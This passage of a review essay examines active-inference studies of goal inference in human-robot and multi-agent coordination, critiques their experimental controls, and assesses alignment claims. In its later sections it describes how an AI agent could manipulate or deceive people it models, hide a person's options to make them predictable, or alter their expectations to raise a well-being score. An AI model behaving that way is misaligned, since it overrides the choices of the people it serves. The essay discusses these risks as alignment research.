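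Torobo and the dancing robot both infer which of their own stored movements a person wants, and in these experiments the person always wanted one of those movements. If a visitor invented a new dance step, the network would have no loop to match it, and the robot could at best settle on the closest one.

### A model fitted to pairs of people

Another way to include real people is to fit an active-inference model to their behaviour afterwards, as *Active Inference Modeling of Socially Shared Cognition in Virtual Reality* (2026) does for 14 students. Two avatars faced each other, and household objects appeared between them one at a time. One partner had to touch only kitchen items and the other only garage items. Half of the trials showed ambiguous objects, such as a camping lantern or a portable stove, and the partners could not talk.

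Each student first completed 24 trials with a computer-controlled partner that misjudged every ambiguous object, then 24 trials with another student. The researchers used the first session to unsettle the students' idea of the categories, so that they could watch pairs of students agree on them in the second.

The model estimates from earlier trials how likely the partner is to touch an object, then refines the estimate with a second layer that gives more weight to recent trials. It scores touching and not touching partly by whether the partner is likely to agree. The more similar the partners' eye movements are, the more agreement counts.

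By the last ambiguous object, the model correctly predicted the partner's action 93% of the time and the participant's own action 100% of the time in human pairs. With the computer-controlled partner, the figures were 86% and 79%. If each of the 14 students contributed one prediction, 93% is 13 correct and 86% is 12, so the difference in partner prediction is one student. The researchers also tried four weights for eye movements and reported the best results on the same data. They acknowledge that the model may be overfitted and that the fixed order of the sessions may have affected the comparison.

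The task may also make the partner easy to predict. The system recorded only the first touch, so if one student touched an object, the other could not. Their categories were opposites, so if one student left an object alone, the other probably touched it. A baseline that predicted that the partner touches whatever the student doesn't might do nearly as well as the model.

The pairs' judgements of ambiguous objects seemed to grow more alike over the session, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), so the pairs may not have come to agree at all. The results on eye movements are inconsistent. The article reports that human pairs were more synchronised than pairs with a computer-controlled partner, but on its main index, where higher means more synchronised, it lists 0.44 for human pairs and 0.61 for the others. A second measure does support the claim, at 0.048 for human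 pairs and −0.005 for the others.

None of the students worked with an active-inference agent. The computer-controlled partner replayed recorded human movements, and the model made its predictions after the sessions. The study can therefore help show whether active inference can describe how people coordinate, but not whether an active-inference agent would coordinate with them.

### When the person does the coordinating

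People adapt to a robot while it tries to adapt to them. In the ring kitchen, for example, people gave way to Carroll and colleagues' agents. A team score would measure the resulting coordination without separating the person's contribution from the robot's.

Chame and Tani's data show this kind of adaptation unusually clearly. The robot revised its latent state during the trials, but its network's connections were fixed, so only the person could carry learning from one trial to the next. With the rigid version, the match between the robot's intention and the person's rose from 0.12 in the first round to 0.30 in the third, while the average force on the joints fell from 2.05 to 1.58 newton-metres. The person was getting more of what they wanted with less effort. Chame and Tani conclude that the person probably did the learning.

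The match improved less with the moderate version, going from 0.56 to 0.59 with a peak of 0.71 in between. This version already responded well, so the person had less to learn. A study that reported only the third round would make the rigid robot look better at inferring intentions than it was with a newcomer.

A robot and a person can also reach agreement because the person gives up their goal. Suppose they start with different goals in 100 trials. The robot adopts the person's goal in 50, and the person gives way in 30 of the others. The pair agrees in 80% of trials, but the robot followed the person in only 50%. To tell who gave way, an experimenter has to know what the person wanted before the interaction began.

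Chame and Tani knew which movement the person was trying to induce because they had assigned it. Sawada and colleagues also fixed the sequence of changes in advance, and the experimenter did not give way to the robot. They consider it a major limitation that the interaction was "not fully interactive", and they want to invite outside participants and let the person and robot take turns leading. But if the person is free to follow as well as lead, the robot's inferences become harder to measure, because instructions no longer give the robot a definite goal to infer.

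An experiment could keep both advantages by privately giving outside participants a goal and changing it at random moments. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) already recruited ten participants for a study of collaborative robots, though it does not rely on active inference. For a handover robot, the experimenter would record when the person's goal changed, when the robot's belief changed, and whether the person repeated or exaggerated a gesture in between. A robot that recognises that the person wants a wrench only after a third, slower gesture may be as accurate as one that recognises it at once, but the person has to put much more effort into communicating the goal.

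To measure how much the robot depends on that help, an experimenter could record people's first attempt at each gesture, replay the recordings to the robot and check how often it identifies the goal. A recorded person cannot slow down, try again or accept the wrong tool. This test works for gestures that the robot only watches, but not for dancing hand in hand, where the force a person applies depends on how the robot moves. For dancing, the experimenter could instead switch off the robot's belief updates in some trials without telling the participant. If the pair still fell into step as often and as quickly, the person would be doing the coordinating.

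## How the demonstrations were tested

Most of the studies described so far had weaker controls than these. The table compares the designs of eight of them.

| Study | Partner | Partner's goal | Runs | Baseline or ablation | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maisto and colleagues, button maze | Agent with a nearly identical model | Inferred, from two live options | 100 per simulation | No evidence from positions; no epistemic term | One graph, with no measure of fit |
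| Friston and Frith, songbirds | Copy, or copy with one different parameter | None (the birds infer the state of a song) | Examples | Birds out of earshot | None |
| Pöppel and colleagues, soup kitchen | Copy, sometimes unaware of the orders | Inferred, from two soups | 20 per setting | No adoption; one cook alone; two rival methods | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, ring | Agent with a better sensor | Given | 180 per version | No theory of mind; no private targets | None |
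| Pitliya and colleagues, grid | Planner without theory of mind | Given | Sample runs | Two planners without theory of mind | None |
| Albarracin and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | Similar agent, or a fixed strategy | Payoffs given; concern for others inferred | 10 to 30 per setting | No learning; no concern for others | None |
| Paterson and colleagues, robotic arm | Simulated user | Inferred, from six pairs of circles | 576 | Robot knows the right pair | None |
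| Chame and Tani, humanoid robot | One person | Inferred, from three movements | 54 | Three versions of the network | One participant |

None of these agents had to choose between more than six goals.

### Success without inference

A high success rate is evidence of goal inference only if the agents would have failed without inferring their partners' goals. Suppose two cooks take turns making either a soup or a salad, and only the first cook knows which. Each dish takes eight steps, and six of them are the same for both. The second cook spends its four turns on shared steps, such as washing vegetables. The first cook does the other two shared steps and the two steps specific to its dish. They finish in eight steps, the fewest possible, even though the second cook gives each dish a probability of 0.5 throughout.

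An experimenter who counted only steps would rate this pair as perfect. Checking the second cook's beliefs would reveal that it wasn't inferring its partner's goal. A cook that was inferring the goal should become nearly certain of it once its partner does something that only one dish needs.

Pöppel and colleagues report only team scores, while Maisto and colleagues measure how closely the two agents' beliefs agree at the start of each trial. That agreement mostly reflects what the agents remember from earlier trials. In their second simulation, where the leader knows the colour, Maisto and colleagues could have reported how often the follower favoured the right colour before either agent reached a button.

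Albarracin and colleagues come closer to a direct measure. They score an agent's predictions of its partner's next move with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Against a partner that always defects, their agent scored 0.001, about the same as giving the right move a 97% probability every time. It cooperated anyway and earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 points a round. The score measures how well the agent predicts moves, not goals, but it rules out bad prediction as the cause of the poor result.

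### Copies and strangers

Self-play tests pair an agent with a copy of itself or a partner from the same training run, while cross-play tests pair it with a partner that has a different design or comes from a different training run.

The difference matters because agents can coordinate through shared habits. Suppose one laboratory builds robots that step to their own right when they meet someone in a corridor, and another builds robots that step to their own left. Robots from the same laboratory always pass each other, but robots from different laboratories step to the same side and collide. Self-play would give both designs a perfect score, although neither robot infers anything about the other.

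How far scores fall with strangers depends on the task and the training. In the ring kitchen, for example, Gessler and colleagues' trained agents lost more than half their score with strangers, but more varied training removed most of the loss. There is much less evidence of this kind for active inference. When Pöppel and colleagues compared their active-inference cooks with trained agents, they left out pairs that mixed the two because the trained agents generally did worse in them.

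Albarracin and colleagues tested one agent against fixed strategies. With tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, each side earned 2.98 points a round, almost the 3 points for constant cooperation. With a partner that always defected, the agent earned 0, a result that testing it only with copies of itself would not have shown.

Performance can also fall in cross-play because the new partner is bad at the task. Wang and colleagues paired five types of cook in every combination, which makes it possible to separate the two causes. Their Bayesian Delegation agents needed 35.3 steps with each other and an average of 48.3 with the four other types. Most of the increase came from two weak types, which needed more than 71 steps even with their own kind. With the other two types, Bayesian Delegation agents needed only 36.6 and 38.3 steps.

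Comparing different focal agents with the same partner is more informative. With the weak partner that always picks its own quickest sub-task, Bayesian Delegation needed 58.9 steps, while a version that never updated its beliefs needed 63.3. With the other weak partner, which never shares a sub-task, they needed 59.1 and 60.4 steps. The standard errors are about 1.6 steps, so watching the partner may have helped in the first case and had no detectable effect in the second.

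### Choosing settings on the test cases

Pöppel and colleagues tried 121 pairs of susceptibilities in each salad-making scenario and reported the result for the best pair. The more pairs they tried, the more chance could have inflated that result.

If every pair had a true success rate of 76%, the observed average without adoption, a typical pair would succeed in about 15 of its 20 runs, but some would do better by chance. If the results are independent, the best of 11 pairs would average 18.0 successes (90%), and the best of 121 would average 19.4 (97%). In a rerun, the winning pair's expected success rate would still be 76%.

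The inflation in the real study is probably smaller, because the nine scenarios differ in difficulty and luck cannot raise the success rate in a scenario where every pair always succeeds. Even so, Pöppel and colleagues note that susceptibility seemed to have little effect on success in two of the three recipes.

At 1.3 seconds per episode, 20 new runs in each of the nine scenarios would take about four minutes. A harder test would be to choose the susceptibilities using eight scenarios and then apply them to the ninth. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would also have to rely on susceptibilities chosen elsewhere, since it can't try 121 settings before starting the task.

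Albarracin and colleagues made a milder choice of this kind. They marked the range where cooperation began to rise with an agent's concern for its partner as the transition, then tested whether behaviour was less stable there than beyond it. Choosing the range after seeing the data favours a positive result, but that choice alone cannot explain the difference they found, because instability was more than twice as large inside the range.

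### What expected free energy adds

An ordinary Bayesian planner can also value information. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and scores each policy by its expected reward plus a bonus for what it expects to learn:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(o)] + w\,I(\pi)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the reward for an outcome, $I(\pi)$ is the expected information gain and $w$ is its weight. If the reward is the log-probability of the outcome under the agent's preferences and $w$ is 1, the score equals the negative of the expected free energy, so the two agents make the same choices.

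Policies X and Y from the first section illustrate the effect of the weight. X is safe, but the agent learns nothing from it, while Y reveals the partner's goal.

| Weight on information | Score of X | Score of Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −1.20 | X |
| 0.5 | −0.54 | −0.86 | X |
| 1 | −0.54 | −0.51 | Y |
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.18 | Y |

Active inference fixes the weight on information at 1, but the designer still controls its relative influence by setting the preferences. Doubling every log-preference changes the ranking of policies in the same way as halving that weight.

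Expected free energy has an information term, which favours exploration, because its definition uses the agent's beliefs from before the future observation, not after it. This term does not follow from the free energy used in perception, either. After a perfect update, that free energy equals the surprise of the observation. If a policy were scored by averaging this surprise over its predicted outcomes, with the agent's preferences standing in for the agent's model, X would score 0.54 and Y 1.20. Lower is better, so the agent would choose X and never explore.

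Albarracin and colleagues accept that their main result does not depend on active inference. They write that any architecture should reproduce it if it separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes. They cite related results from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot shares a human's reward function but has to infer it. They defend active inference as providing a "common currency", because it combines an agent's own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information in one quantity. A Bayesian reinforcement learner could also trade these off, they say, but its designers would have to add the last two separately.

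Their own simulation weakens this defence. Its agents choose actions by adding expected payoffs, in points, to information gain, in nats, rather than by using their preference distributions. If the experimenters doubled every payoff, the game would be strategically the same, but information would count for half as much relative to payoffs. They have also not yet run the simulation without the information term, so the term's effect on behaviour is unknown.

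None of the eight studies compares active inference with a matched Bayesian planner. Pitliya and colleagues used active inference in both conditions, so their comparison tests the effect of theory of mind. Maisto and colleagues found that the leader signalled less without the epistemic term, but a Bayesian planner with an information bonus would have a similar term. The cooks in Pöppel and colleagues' study never compute expected free energy.

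Researchers would learn nothing new from testing a planner with a weight of exactly 1, because it is the same agent under another name. They would learn more by trying several weights and checking whether 1 works well across many tasks.

### Goal inference by other methods

Robots can infer human goals without active inference. In their review, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) find that researchers often use Bayes' rule or Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices with uncertain results. Others train neural networks to map behaviour directly to goals. They also find that most of this work covers narrow tasks, oversimplifies people's intentions and predicts only a short way ahead.

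Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that tries to draw out its partner's goal. It steers the person toward critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot measures this by

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal $i$, and $D$ is the distance between two such distributions. Suppose there are three possible recipes, and $D$ is 1 when two distributions do not overlap. If two recipes call for sugar next and the third calls for salt, $M$ is 2. If all three call for a spoon, $M$ is 0.

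The robot plans up to four actions ahead. It prefers actions that many recipes need, which leaves the more revealing ones to the person. For instance, oatmeal needs salt and a parfait needs sugar. If the robot is unsure which dish the person wants, it fetches a spoon and lets the person choose between salt and sugar.

In simulation, the robot and a simulated person made 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when neither wasted a move.

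| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Decision points without the history of actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, adapted to taking turns | 11.0 |

Ghose and colleagues measured goal inference separately. The robot typically made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. They also tested each half of the planner alone. A robot that only chose widely useful actions guessed the recipe well but wasted more steps than one that only tried to change its beliefs, which guessed poorly. Accurate guesses therefore don't guarantee efficient cooking, even within one system.

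The information-gain method in the table is the closest to an active-inference agent, since it adds an information bonus to a reward. But it rewards actions that fit the most likely recipe, while expected free energy averages over all the recipes. If six of ten equally likely recipes need yogurt and one needs an onion, averaging favours the yogurt, but a robot that acts on only one recipe may fetch the onion. One therefore cannot predict how an active-inference agent would do from the 7.02 extra steps.

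These results also have the same weakness as self-play, because the simulated person followed the same 30 recipes that supplied the robot's training data and so always fitted the robot's model. The only evidence from a real robot comes from two meals cooked with one of the researchers. The full method took one extra step for one meal and three for the other, while the other methods took seven to ten.

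*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, lets the person switch recipes partway through. The robot infers a switch when no recipe fits the actions it has been tracking. It then discards the past actions that the fewest recipes share, until the rest fit a recipe again. In one demonstration, a researcher who had been making a smoothie poured yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot soon inferred that the new goal was a parfait.

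The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of recipes and three kinds of simulated person: one who never switched, one who switched, and one who switched and made mistakes on 10% of steps. When the person switched, the robot settled on the right goal sooner than a Bayesian filter that only observed. When the person did not switch, both settled at about the midpoint. This inference problem is much harder than choosing between two buttons, but the robot still needs a complete list of possible goals.

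Neither robot comes with a model of how two people coordinate. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) fitted one to data from pairs of people whose hands were mechanically connected. Both people had to reach the same target while keeping the force between them low, but each had to pass through a different point on the way, and neither knew the other's point.

In the model, each player predicts the partner's next action with a Kalman filter:

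$$x_{t+1} = A\,[\,x_t + K(y_t - x_t)\,]$$

In this simplified form, $x$ is the predicted action, $y$ is what the player sensed, $K$ is the weight on the new evidence and $A$ is how much the player retains from one trial to the next. If a player with $K = 0.5$ and $A = 0.9$ predicted 0 and sensed 10, the next prediction is 4.5. If the player's senses are noisier and $K = 0.25$, the next prediction is 2.25. The player then chooses an action with a low expected cost, with some randomness that fades over the trials.

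De Vicariis and colleagues fitted the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that made the recorded movements most probable. They report that it captures well how the pairs' performance changed over time. The model has no information bonus, and it predicts only the partner's next action, with no hidden state for the partner's goal. An active-inference model that fitted the same data would therefore be evidence that people infer each other's goals only if it also predicted something that this simpler model gets wrong.

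### A stronger test

Researchers could answer all four questions (whether the agent infers the goal, copes with strangers, works without tuning on the test cases and needs active inference) in one experiment. The button maze would do, with a new colour drawn for every trial and all beliefs reset, so that memory could not replace inference. They would build four versions of the focal agent from the same generative model:

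- an active-inference agent, with a weight of 1 on information
- a Bayesian planner whose weight the researchers choose on practice mazes
- the same planner with a weight of 0
- an agent whose belief about its partner's goal never changes

All four agents should choose with the same amount of randomness. Albarracin and colleagues point out that some planners divide a plan's total score by its length, which makes an agent that looks further ahead choose more randomly. Researchers who don't control for this could mistake the extra randomness for an effect of planning.

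Each version would then work with each of these partners:

| Partner | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A copy of the focal agent | Performance in self-play |
| A planner that prefers different routes | Whether the agent depends on shared habits |
| A planner that makes a wrong move 10% of the time | Whether one stray step misleads the agent |
| A planner that sometimes changes its goal midway | Whether the agent can revise a confident belief |
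| A planner that cannot see the focal agent | Whether a leader signals only when a signal can help |

In the first four rows, the partner knows the colour and the focal agent has to infer it. In the last row, the focal agent knows the colour, and the researchers compare its route with the one it takes for a partner that can see.

The experiment would need 400 trials for each of the 20 combinations, or 8,000 in total, plus 1,600 for the comparison with sighted partners. The standard error of each success rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers would fix every setting using the practice mazes, then run these trials on new mazes, including some where walls force a partner to walk away from its goal at first.

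In each trial where the partner knows the colour, they would record the probability that the focal agent gives to the true goal just before the partner turns toward a button. They would report the accuracy of these inferences alongside the success rate, and compare it with chance and with the accuracy of an ideal observer that knows exactly how the partner chooses its moves. On some routes even that observer can only guess, so the agent should not be penalised for guessing there too.

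If the agent with the unchanging belief succeeded as often as the others, the task would not require goal inference. If the planner with the tuned weight did better than active inference on the new mazes, a fixed weight of 1 would be a disadvantage. If the two did equally well and both beat the planner with a weight of 0, valuing information would help, but researchers could get that benefit without active inference.

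## What a claim about alignment would still need

An agent that did well in that experiment would be good at inferring an unfamiliar partner's goal. Some active-inference researchers go further and propose that artificial agents able to model people's beliefs and goals could come to act in line with them, which is one meaning of AI alignment.

### The claim

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of stages for AI. At the sympathetic intelligence stage, an AI can take the perspective of its users. At the last, shared intelligence, many such systems coordinate with each other and with people. Shared goals would come from shared generative models, much as the songbirds keep together because they share a model of the song. The white paper gives a timeframe of two years for the sympathetic stage and eight for the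 shared one.

It also lists the theory behind both stages as established. For sympathetic intelligence, it cites the Twenty Questions dialogues, whose agents do not represent who is speaking. For shared intelligence, its four citations include the simulation of two agents on a ring, in which the modellers gave the weak agent its partner's targets. Neither simulation comes close to an AI that works out what a person wants.

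Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues make the argument in more detail in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024). An active-inference agent's preferences are part of its generative model. If people work the same way, an AI that learned a person's generative model would also have learned what the person wants. Its designers would then have it choose actions that fulfil those preferences.

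This argument requires an agent to infer others' preferences and then adopt them. Da Costa and colleagues do not claim that the first step leads to the second, and they write that a competitive agent could use a good model of others to manipulate or deceive them. They also call their proposal conceptual, because nobody has yet built agents that can learn the structure of a partner's model when it differs from their own.

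### Knowing a goal without caring about it

Albarracin and colleagues test the two steps separately in simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent keeps many candidate descriptions of its partner. Each description specifies how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reacts to the agent's moves, how consistent it is, and how much weight, $\lambda$, it gives to the other player's payoff. After each round, the agent shifts probability toward the descriptions that best predicted the partner's move.

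The researchers compared three kinds of agent, with 25 runs of 100 rounds for each pairing. The table shows how agents of each kind did with a partner of the same kind.

| Both agents | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, no learning about the partner | 0% | 100% |
| $\lambda = 0$, learning | 0% | 96% |
| $\lambda = 0.6$, learning | 95% | 0% |

Giving weight to the partner's payoff produced mutual cooperation, but learning about the partner did not. When an agent with $\lambda = 0.6$ met one with $\lambda = 0$, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and earned 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner.

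The payoffs explain both results. The last two columns of the next table show how much an agent values each outcome when it weights its own payoff by $1-\lambda$ and its partner's by $\lambda$.

| Partner's move | Agent's move | Agent gets | Partner gets | Value at $\lambda = 0$ | Value at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
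| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 0$, defecting is better whatever the partner does, so a better prediction cannot change the choice. At $\lambda = 0.6$, cooperating is always better, by 2 points against a defector and 1 point against a cooperator. The margin is larger against a defector because the agent gives up only one point by cooperating and the partner gains four. An agent that becomes more certain its partner will defect therefore has more reason to cooperate, so accurate prediction did not protect the exploited agent.

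At $\lambda = 0.3$, the agent does the opposite of what a reciprocating partner would do. Cooperating scores 0.5 higher than defecting if the partner is sure to defect, and 0.5 lower if the partner is sure to cooperate. At the researchers' precision of 4, two agents should both cooperate in about 78% of rounds if they both expect defection, and in about 1% if they both expect cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues report 78% with one fixed method of predicting the partner and 1.5% with another, for agents with the same $\lambda$. These figures fit if the first method predicts defection and the second predicts cooperation. In that case, the agents would have cooperated far more often because they wrongly expected each other to defect.

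A selfish agent may also cooperate because doing so earns it more points. Suppose an agent with $\lambda = 0$ plans two rounds ahead against tit-for-tat, which is about to cooperate and will then copy the agent's move. Cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent therefore cooperates, and if it replans each round, it keeps cooperating. In the simulations, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised an agent's cooperation with tit-for-tat from 47% to 95% at $\lambda = 0.3$. Such cooperation depends on the partner's ability to retaliate, so it would do little to protect people from an AI they could not punish.

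Albarracin and colleagues suggest making an agent's concern depend on how much concern it infers in its partner. This would protect the agent from exploitation, but it is a doubtful rule for an AI assistant. People do not owe an assistant concern for its payoffs, and an assistant that stopped caring about an indifferent user would be less aligned. Exploitation matters more when the assistant represents someone else, for example in a negotiation, or when a user wants help harming other people.

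Both agents in a cooperative task have the same reward, so $\lambda$ doesn't affect what they do. A version of the button maze with separate rewards could directly test an agent's concern for its partner. Each agent would be rewarded for pressing its own colour, and the focal agent could use one extra move to open a door that shortens its partner's route. The experiment would vary the focal agent's $\lambda$ and whether it knows its partner's colour. If inferring a goal were enough for alignment, agents with $\lambda = 0$ would open the door more often once they knew the colour. Given their rewards, however, these agents should open it only through random error.

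### Goals outside the list

The agents usually infer a partner's goal from a short list that includes the correct one. A person's goal may not be on any list a designer would write, and an agent using Bayes' rule would then divide all the probability among the listed goals, even though none is correct.

Suppose a kitchen robot can infer only two goals, making tea and making coffee, but the person is preparing a cold compress. The person takes four actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.06 if the goal is tea and 0.02 if it is coffee. Each action triples the odds in favour of tea, although it would be unusual for either drink.

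A designer could add a third hypothesis, "something else", with a prior of 0.02. This hypothesis makes no specific prediction, so it assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of the five actions available at each step.

| Actions seen | Tea, with two goals listed | Tea, with "something else" added | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
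| 3 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The robot that considers only two possible goals for the person, tea and coffee, ends up almost certain of the wrong one. At a probability of 0.99, only about 0.07 nats of uncertainty remain between the two, so asking the person has almost no epistemic value. Expected free energy rewards an agent for resolving uncertainty that its model represents, and this robot's model represents no uncertainty about whether its list of goals is complete.

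Adding "something else" to the list of goals is easy, but it helps only when the person's actions don't fit any listed goal well. Someone filling a hot-water bottle starts by boiling the kettle, just as they would for tea. The robot would become confident that the person wanted tea and might put a teabag in a mug before anything looked wrong. Even when the robot concludes that the goal is "something else", it still doesn't know how to help, although it has a good reason to stop and ask.

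Da Costa and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, structure learning, in which the agent learns which variables and causes its model should contain. The agent could then add a goal to its model of a partner that the designers never considered. Da Costa and colleagues criticise earlier work on cooperation for sorting partners into a fixed set of profiles, and they point to computational psychiatry, where researchers routinely compare several models to find the one that best explains a patient's choices. But those researchers also write down the candidate models first. An agent that invents new candidates needs a way to tell a new goal from a mistake, a habit or a change of mind.

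The recipe-inferring robot of Ghose and colleagues would be a good way to test this. Researchers could remove one of its 30 recipes at a time, have the simulated person cook the missing dish, and record how often the robot becomes at least 90% confident of a wrong recipe. They should separately analyse dishes that share their first steps with a listed recipe, because those are the hardest to detect. A robot that could learn new recipes would also have to recognise the missing dish when the person cooked it again.

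### Goals and habits that look the same

A complete list would still not be enough, because the same behaviour can come from different goals. The usual formula for choosing a policy already allows this. It combines habits, $\mathbf{E}$, with the expected free energy, $\mathbf{G}$. Suppose a partner presses red 80% of the time and $\gamma = 1$. At least three explanations fit exactly:

| Odds on red from habit alone | What the partner prefers | Chance of pressing red |
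|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Red (its $G$ is lower by 1.39) | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | Neither | 80% |
| 16 to 1 | Blue (its $G$ is lower by 1.39) | 80% |

A difference of 1.39 in $G$ changes the odds by a factor of four, so a partner that prefers blue can still press red four times in five out of habit. A helpful agent would steer this partner toward blue, but it could not learn the partner's preference by watching the button presses.

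Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

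More observation cannot solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the goal is still undetermined. Moving the buttons might expose a simple habit of turning left, but a planner that can include a different habit for every situation can fit the new evidence too.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They argue that this doesn't help, for two reasons:

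- Any explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same, and the program needs only a few extra symbols.
- Some useless explanations are very simple. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. An assistant that believed this would help people make their mistakes more efficiently.

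They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation would be longer than the useless ones. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

The realistic explanation may be short after all if goals and a planning process really do generate human behaviour, because the shortest program for that behaviour might then contain both. This is a fair objection to the unproved part of the argument, but it does not rule out the reversed explanation, which would be almost as short.

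The stronger reply is that people infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI could use such assumptions too, and with enough data a few might suffice. Armstrong and Mindermann favour looking for weak assumptions, because an AI with a wrong model of human rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

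Active-inference agents make strong assumptions about how their partners plan. The maze agents assume that a partner plans as they do, and Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer another's model by assuming that the other minimises expected free energy. These assumptions hold in simulations where both agents run the same program, but people systematically deviate from any such rule. An observer that treats every mistake as random noise will eventually misinterpret a person's repeated mistake as a goal.

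An AI can also ask people what they want, which usually gives better evidence than watching them choose between buttons. But answers are still behaviour, and an AI that relies on them assumes that people understand the question and mean what they say. That assumption seems reasonable for a request such as "pass me the wrench", but less so when an AI asks what someone wants from their career. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions can change how people report their own values.

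Researchers could test how well an agent separates goals from habits by giving participants a habit that conflicts with their goal. They would pay participants to press red for 200 trials, then privately tell them that only pressing blue now earns money. Many would probably still press red a few times by mistake, especially under time pressure. Because the researchers would know the participants' goal, they could check whether the agent attributes these presses to habit or to a continuing preference for red. They should report this result separately from how well the agent predicts the next press, because it could predict every mistaken press while inferring the wrong goal.

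### Making a person easier to predict

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about a person by learning more about them or by making their behaviour less varied. Friston and colleagues write that maximising model evidence roughly means making the world "as predictable as possible". They see this as a reason for agents to develop shared models and understand each other. Murray-Smith and colleagues expect a pair of active-inference agents to move into a region where each can predict the other, which they consider an advantage because the agents would not need accurate models of unusual behaviour. If one of the pair is a person, that unusual behaviour may include things the person wants to do.

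Suppose an assistant sets the lunch menu for someone who wants soup on 60% of days and salad on the other 40%. With both on the menu, even an assistant with a perfect model has an average surprise of 0.67 nats per lunch, because it can't tell which one the person wants that day. If it hides the salad, the surprise falls to zero because the person can only choose soup.

Expected free energy also rewards the agent for learning, so it does not always favour hiding the salad. The table gives each policy's score, where lower is better. An informative choice fully reveals what the person wants that day, but the agent learns nothing from the choice if it treats it as noise.

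| Agent's preference for soup | Offer both, choice informative | Offer both, choice treated as noise | Hide the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

In both rows, the agent hides the salad if it treats the choice as noise. If the choice is informative, the agent leaves the salad on the menu unless its preference for soup is above about 0.84. A designer might set a preference that strong by mistake, or the agent might learn it from a few weeks in which the person happened to eat a lot of soup.

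The same researchers give reasons to expect less steering. Friston and colleagues warn against "pathologies of alignment", such as the loss of a healthy diversity of perspectives, and argue that collective intelligence needs people who know different things. Murray-Smith and colleagues note that curiosity leads agents to seek states they are unsure about. They also propose measuring a user's freedom by how many preferred states the user can reach, and in how many ways. These measurements would be useful, but neither paper shows that an agent minimising expected free energy would preserve this freedom without a separate preference for it.

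Da Costa and colleagues would have the agent care about the person's well-being, which they define as the log evidence for the person's own generative model. By this measure, a person does well when the world matches what their model expects and prefers. But an agent can also raise the score by changing what the person expects. Suppose someone's model gives a probability of 0.9 to getting a job, and they don't get it. The log evidence is $\ln 0.1$, or −2.30. If the agent had persuaded them to lower that probability to 0.5 beforehand, the log evidence would have been −0.69, which is 1.61 nats higher, though they would still have no job. Scoring outcomes with the person's original model would remove this incentive, but it would also ignore any changes of mind that the person reached freely.

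Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game, in 2016. The robot shares the person's reward, so it gains from predicting the person only when that helps it serve them. If the person's reward is 1 for getting the lunch they want and 0 otherwise, offering both dishes earns an average of 1 and hiding the salad earns 0.6, so the robot offers both, however hard the person's choice is to predict.

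By definition, an assistance game corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the Prisoner's Dilemma model. It provides no method for giving a real system that objective, and it still requires a list of possible rewards and an assumption about how people act on them. A robot that was wrongly certain the person always wanted soup would hide the salad to save time. The basic game also treats the person's reward as fixed, so it provides no way to score a robot that changes what the person wants.

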